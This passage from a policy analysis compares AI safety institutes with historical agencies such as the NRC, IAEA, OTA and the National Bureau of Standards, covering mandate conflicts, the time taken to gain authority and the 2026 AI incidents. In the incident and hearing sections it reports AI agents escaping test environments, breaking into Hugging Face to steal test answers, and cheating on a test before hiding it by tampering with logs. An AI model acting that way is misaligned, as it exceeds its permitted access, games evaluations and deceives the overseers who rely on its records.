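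The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the renamed US center "pro-innovation" and said that it would "evaluate and enhance" American AI. The center now had to look for flaws in American companies' systems while defending those companies against foreign regulation and ensuring American "dominance" of international AI standards. The 2025 change therefore combined promotion and scrutiny, which Congress had separated when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission.

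Carrigan's penalty may not apply in full, because the center does not regulate. Agencies that combined research and development with other work scored no worse than the rest. But the center's roles still conflict. An official who looks for flaws in a company's model and also argues abroad for less regulation of that company has a reason to understate the flaws.

The closest precedent for the center's change is probably the Atomic Energy Commission in 1954, when Congress told the eight-year-old commission both to help build an industry and to keep it safe. Congress took twenty years to undo that decision. One case is weak evidence, and the commission had enormous powers that the center lacks. Still, it suggests that this kind of conflict can do harm for a long time before anyone removes it.

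### The case for staying close to industry and government

Separation also has drawbacks. Carrigan concludes that combining regulation with other functions can be better when the tasks need a lot of coordination, and repeats that conclusion in a later book. Officials at the US Federal Reserve made this argument in 2010, when Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Fed. They said that supervising banks gave them information they needed to set interest rates and lend in a crisis, and Congress let the Fed keep that role.

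An AI safety institute depends even more on information that companies hold. The US center signed agreements with three more developers in May 2026, eleven months after its mandate became friendlier to industry. That change may have helped, although the companies also had reasons to please an administration that was about to restrict a competitor's exports. The agreements expanded the center's access, but publication stopped soon afterwards, so the public has seen little of what they produced.

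Closeness to the executive can bring money and attention. Carrigan and Poole observe that political appointees are better at getting programmes through when that takes political manoeuvring, while independent agencies may have nobody to defend their budgets. Some scholars think this happened to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. Observers made a similar point when they told ABC News that the White House link could benefit the US center. The UK institute's experience also supports this view, since its technology chief advises the prime minister and it has grown quickly while continuing to publish.

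But closeness to politicians hurts performance. In studies using the same budget-office scores, agencies run by political appointees did worse than those run by career officials, apparently because appointees often had little relevant experience. Political appointments can also change an agency's behavior quickly. When President Ronald Reagan appointed a pro-industry general counsel to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1981, the number of lawsuits it brought dropped almost at once, and it rose just as abruptly when the counsel left.

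That rebound suggests that an agency can recover from a hostile leader if its staff and legal powers are intact, as the employment commission's were. The US center has lost some of its staff and never had legal powers, so it is in a weaker position to recover.

The IAEA has both promoted nuclear technology and inspected its use since 1957, without having to choose between the two. Developing countries wanted its technical help, which gave them a reason to tolerate its inspectors. But according to a review of Elisabeth Röhrlich's history of the agency (Toynbee Prize Foundation, 2024), states that received nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons. Promotion may have made inspection technically harder as well as politically possible.

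### What eleven cases can support

Turbulence, an early mandate shift, a founding law and a focusing event are four yes-or-no factors that can combine in 16 ways, so eleven bodies cannot cover every combination. Political scientists call this the problem of many variables and few cases. Collier's *The Comparative Method* reviews the work of Arend Lijphart, who considered comparisons of a few cases weaker than statistics or experiments but stronger than single case studies, and a good first step towards a statistical study.

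With so few cases, comparing similar agencies is more informative than counting cases. OTA and the Chemical Safety Board were both small American bodies with their own statutes and no regulatory powers, and both lost a leader early. The later threat to OTA came from Congress and the threat to the Board came from the president, which explains their different fates better than the early trouble does.

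The NRC and the Minerals Management Service are a looser pair. Both oversaw the safety of an energy industry, and both were in charge when that industry had its worst accident in the United States. The Interior Department had created the Minerals Management Service itself and began to dismantle it about a month after the spill started. President Jimmy Carter could not do the same to the NRC because its existence and structure rested on an act of Congress. This pair suggests that a founding statute helps protect an agency, which is consistent with Lewis but not with the count of eleven.

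Party politics could also cause agencies both to lose their directors and to close, making it look as if losing a director leads to closure. Lewis found that agencies are more likely to close when a different party holds the presidency, and a new president is also likely to replace an agency's director. The loss of a director may still help forecast closure as long as the same politics continue, but it wouldn't show what to fix. If party politics is the real danger, finding the US center a permanent director would do little to protect it, while a statute might do more.

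Hindsight affects the early codes themselves. In 1987, when the IAEA was thirty years old and well established, Fischer called its start "shaky", and a rough beginning made its later success more impressive. He also recalled that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind for the agency, chiefly reversing the nuclear arms race, and that by 1957 none was likely to be achieved soon. Judged by those tasks, the agency's performance would be poor rather than mixed. At the outset, many people saw safeguards as a stopgap until the great powers agreed to disarm. Safeguards became the measure of the agency's success only after they had turned out to be its most important work.

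Historians are also tempted to give elaborate explanations of famous cases. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, warns against "complexification based on extreme cases", and argues that the bias should worry even researchers who do not want to generalise. The NRC's recovery after Three Mile Island is such a case. Historians can easily find a series of reasons why the crisis made the NRC better, but it is hard to know which of them would apply to another agency.

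A proper test would need many more agencies. Suppose 75 percent of effective agencies and 50 percent of ineffective ones had turbulent starts, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. By the usual formula, a test would need about 58 agencies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 percent significance level. Lewis's data alone contain 251 closures, so there are enough cases, but someone would first have to code each agency's early years and performance.

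## Whether AI safety institutes are similar enough for the comparison

A base rate from older agencies is useful only if AI safety institutes resemble those agencies in ways that affected how the agencies turned out. Most of the published debate is about whether AI resembles nuclear technology, but an agency's fate also depends on its legal position, its budget and the companies or governments it has to deal with.

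### The nuclear model and its critics

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, both proposed an international AI agency like the IAEA. The comparison is attractive because nuclear technology is the best-documented case of governments trying to control something both useful and potentially catastrophic. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) make the broader point that governments have managed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases.

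Critics reply that governments first had to agree on the danger. *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) argues that states act together only once they agree on a threat, and that nobody had yet shown a credible way that AI could destroy the world. *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argues that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what nuclear weapons do, but that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI.

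The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich considers this account of the nuclear age too simple. She notes that several people involved in early nuclear policy thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading, and that the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to them as AI's does to policymakers now. The IAEA's early years support her view, since governments that all knew about Hiroshima still quarrelled over whether to have inspectors. The critics' objection has also weakened since 2023, because AI agents have escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems. Those break-ins did harm but were far from a catastrophe, and governments still disagree about how serious the danger is.

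The critics' other main argument is that a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and leave measurable traces, whereas anyone can copy software. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that a country's first nuclear weapon changes its strategic position at once, while AI becomes more valuable gradually, so inspectors would have no clear threshold to enforce.

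Defenders of the analogy point to advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, thinks the comparison between nuclear material and computing power is better than many people believe. Uppsala University research (2026) on past inspection regimes found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as much as countries inspecting each other did. It suggests monitoring computing power continuously, with visits as a backstop. But smugglers have reportedly moved advanced chips into China on a large scale, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. The IAEA missed several secret enrichment plants, and the critics are probably right that a secret AI project would be harder to find.

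### Other precedents

The critics of the nuclear model recommend other older technical bodies instead. Afina and Lewis prefer the IPCC, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and AI Frontiers recommends the FDA, the ITU and ICAO. A forecast based on these bodies would not be clearly more hopeful than one based on the nuclear model. ICAO, for example, was very slow to check on its members.

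*A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration* (Coral, 2024) prefers to model AI on the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA. Coral calls the nuclear analogy counterproductive because it encourages people to hoard access to AI and think only about risk. Coral argues that universities, national laboratories and companies should cooperate to spread the benefits, as they did with the genome.

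The genome project is a good precedent for shared research, including some of what the institutes' international network does, but a poor one for testing. It had a defined end point, and its scientists did not have to tell a rich company that its main product was unsafe. Its success shows that countries can cooperate on a large technical task, but it tells us little about how an agency fares when its findings cost somebody money.

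*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, defends historical comparisons on different grounds. It argues that they can be useful even when two technologies differ a lot, because they supply concepts and warnings about approaches that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to read nuclear history, but none of them involves forecasting, and a base rate does need similar cases. Röhrlich's conclusion that history offers lessons and not blueprints also applies to base rates.

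### Which way the differences push

The American and British institutes were both created by executive decision, without a founding statute. In Lewis's data, agencies created this way closed more often than those created by statute, which lowers the US center's chance of survival. A statute would protect the British institute less, because the government normally controls Parliament and could repeal it. Still, the IPCC has lasted 38 years without a treaty of its own.

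**AI safety institutes can test models only if the companies consent.** This lowers their chance of gaining authority more than any other difference. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes how the NRC can investigate an accident and then change the safety rules, and how the FAA imposed stricter requirements on co-pilots after a 2009 crash. An institute can do neither. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), depending on companies for access also creates a risk of capture and makes officials less keen on tougher enforcement. The IAEA needed consent too, but a government that signed a safeguards agreement took on a legal duty, whereas an AI company can decline the next test.

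The lack of a scarce material to track would matter greatly to an agency looking for secret AI projects. It matters much less to an institute that tests a named model from a known company, so it hardly changes the estimate for the institutes' present work. It will matter more if open-weight models stay only a few months behind the best closed ones.

Frontier AI is developed by a few very rich firms, which makes it easier to test the whole industry but harder to gain power over it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough that a government could perhaps assess their models faster and more independently than private auditors. But those firms can outbid any government for staff and can lobby against new government powers. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, argues that one AI company's mistake could hurt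 all the others, and that the companies could regulate themselves, as nuclear utilities did. Self-regulation was easier for the utilities because most of them sold power in separate territories and did not compete.

AI safety institutes are national bodies, while the IAEA and ICAO are treaty organisations. International organisations are less likely than American agencies to close in their first decade, so including these two overstates an institute's chance of survival. But a national institute can gain powers from a single legislature, whereas the IAEA needed dozens of governments to agree. This advantage is smaller for the UK institute, because Parliament has limited power over American companies.

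An office that only tests and reports can do good work early because, compared with a regulator, it needs no enforcement staff and makes fewer decisions that companies can fight in court. Its findings are also easier to ignore. This raises the estimate of how well such an office will perform and lowers the estimate of how much authority it will have. OTA, for example, produced good studies for years without gaining any legal power.

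The older agencies were sometimes deceived by the people they inspected, as the IAEA was by Iraq, but they also never had to inspect something that might itself work against the inspection. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the head of the evaluation group METR said at the September 2026 hearing that OpenAI's agents had cheated on a test and then spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. This difference lowers the estimate for the institutes' performance, but the older agencies' histories don't show by how much.

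### Standards laboratories as a closer match

The US center's parent body, NIST, was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. Like the center, the bureau tested private companies' products, belonged to the Commerce Department and could not regulate anyone. *Political currents* (Martin, 2025) describes the bureau's best-known political fight in detail. That fight resembles the center's troubles more closely than anything at the IAEA or the NRC.

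In 1948 a Californian entrepreneur, Jess Ritchie, began pressing the bureau to exempt a powder called AD-X2 from its general warning against battery additives. The bureau tested AD-X2 repeatedly and found that it did nothing. The Post Office then barred Ritchie's company from doing business by mail. Sinclair Weeks, the new commerce secretary, had chaired a company that used and liked the product. In March 1953 Weeks forced out the bureau's director, Allen Astin, saying the bureau had ignored "the play of the market place".

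Scientific societies protested, and scores of the bureau's technical staff threatened to resign. Weeks agreed within three weeks to let Astin stay while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the tests. The academy supported the bureau that autumn, and Astin remained director until 1969. But Weeks never officially accepted that the bureau was right about the additive, according to the American Physical Society (APS, 2024). The Post Office lifted its order, and Ritchie went on selling the powder.

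The bureau kept its director and its independence, but its correct finding had no lasting effect on the product. Martin attributes the bureau's victory to organised pressure from scientists rather than the strength of the test results, which senators never fully accepted. No comparable campaign reversed Collin Burns's removal from the US center in 2026.

Standards laboratories are probably the closest class for the center's structure and daily work. Their history suggests that the center is more likely to survive than American agencies in general but less likely to gain legal authority, since NIST is 125 years old and still leaves most enforcement to others. The 1953 dispute is only one case and cannot supply a base rate. NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, was also 52 years old by that time, with its own statute and supporters throughout industry. A count of standards laboratories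 founded in many countries, including those that governments later closed or absorbed, would be more useful.

### How long authority took

Time is probably the most important difference. The next table shows how many years after its founding each body first gained real authority, meaning either effective powers over most of its field or a law or treaty that followed from its findings.

| Body and starting year | Step that gave it real authority | Years |
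|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 1988 | Climate convention, after its first report, 1992 | 4 |
| NRC, 1975 | Much firmer use of its powers after Three Mile Island, 1980 | 5 |
| US aviation regulator, 1926 | Civil Aeronautics Act, 1938 | 12 |
| OTA, 1974 | Law restricting lie detector tests, 1988 | 14 |
| IAEA, 1957 | Whole-country safeguards in force in Japan and much of Western Europe, 1977 | 20 |
| ICAO, 1947 | Regular mandatory audits, 1999 | 52 |

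The median is 13 years, but this counts only bodies that gained authority. Four others in the earlier comparison never did: the UN Atomic Energy Commission, the air navigation commission, the Air Safety Board and the Minerals Management Service. With them included, the median is between 20 and 52 years. The Chemical Safety Board is not included because it is unclear when companies began to follow its advice.

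These figures depend on judgments about which milestone and starting date to use. The IAEA could inspect some reactors after five years, and the NRC had its legal powers from the day it opened. If we count from 1954, when the Atomic Energy Commission first had to oversee civilian safety, nuclear regulation took 26 years to reach the same point.

The institutes also started unusually early in their technology's development. Congress created the American car safety agency in 1966, after decades of rising road deaths, and gave it the power to set standards. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) quotes the campaigner Ralph Nader's claim that such safety programmes had saved more than 150,000 lives by 1985. An agency founded after the harm is obvious can have powers from the start, so the institutes may look slow simply because governments founded them before most people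 had seen any harm.

Forecasts of AI progress differ by decades. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years, when the oldest institutes will be almost five years old. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it is aiming for March 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates for a broader milestone, AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, in 2047. The two sets of forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because automated researchers could arrive long before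 the broader milestone or bring it much closer.

Suppose that an institute has an 80 percent chance of gaining real authority eventually, and that the six waits in the table are a fair guide to how long this takes. Two of the six were five years or less, so the chance that it has authority by late 2028 is one third of 80 percent, or about 27 percent. Five of the six were 20 years or less, so the chance by 2047 is about 67 percent.

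Even 27 percent is too high, because the NRC had legal powers when it opened and the IPCC didn't need permission to read published research. The fastest of the other four took 12 years. If an institute needs 15 years, it will gain real authority in 2038. That is early enough if the long forecasts are right, but a decade late if the short ones are, in which case an institute's present access and staff matter more than its eventual powers.

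### Bursts after shocks

A median wait may be misleading if institutions change suddenly. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI described the pattern to Transformer in summer 2026 as "punctuated equilibria", long quiet periods broken by short bursts of legislation. Bullock suggested that nothing might happen for a while, until a frightening event created interest in strengthening the US center. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may be politically possible only in a crisis.

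In the older cases, the long delay was usually the wait for a shock rather than the response to it. Khoo notes that the IAEA's members adopted two conventions within five months of the Chernobyl disaster. The Federal Aviation Agency took up its duties two and a half years after the Grand Canyon collision, and the Additional Protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq.

Bullock's argument therefore makes the forecast more uncertain without clearly shortening the expected wait. An institute could gain powers next year or remain as it is until the 2040s. Waiting for a shock is also a riskier plan for AI than it was for aviation, where each crash harmed only the people aboard or nearby. The harm from a first serious AI disaster might be just as limited, but people who fear losing control of AI altogether doubt there would be time to legislate afterwards.

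A burst may also strengthen a different body. Congress responded to the crashes of the 1950s by replacing the Civil Aeronautics Administration, and it could likewise favor a new regulator over the US center.

### The AI incidents of 2026

The first shock of 2026 came in April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose skill at finding security flaws alarmed officials. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate afterwards, particularly among Trump administration officials who had dismissed such risks. The export controls on Anthropic's models and the June executive order on voluntary testing followed within about two months.

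In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. According to testimony that Liu reports, roughly 700 of the about 10,000 agents OpenAI had launched took part in the break-in. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, asked whether this was the "Three Mile Island for AI" that some security experts had thought necessary before governments would act. Anthropic then found three similar, less serious incidents in its own records.

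Politicians reacted quickly. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after disclosing further incidents, according to Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026).

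Some of the activity in Congress that looks like a response was already under way. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, but *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that its discussion draft was already seven weeks old. By late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) expected nothing from Congress before the midterm elections except a weak measure on electricity costs. None of the three major proposals for a regulator had become law by early December.

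Neither Mythos nor the Hugging Face break-in has yet been a focusing event for the institutes, since a focusing event has to change an agency's powers. The US center gained no authority, and October's order to report security incidents came from the president's task force. The UK institute gained work and attention in November but no legal powers. So far, these shocks have increased the White House's control over AI much more than the center's. It is still early, though. Less than five months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the start of December, and aviation reform took far longer after the Grand Canyon collision.

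Earlier incidents had led to even less. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several that policymakers largely ignored, including attacks on nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 in which AI did around three quarters of the work. The essay suggests that the July incident attracted attention partly because OpenAI stressed how serious it was, while news of the Mexican attacks came from lesser-known security firms. If so, an institute that explains an incident publicly and with authority can affect whether reform follows. The UK institute can still do this, but the US center has published no assessments since June.
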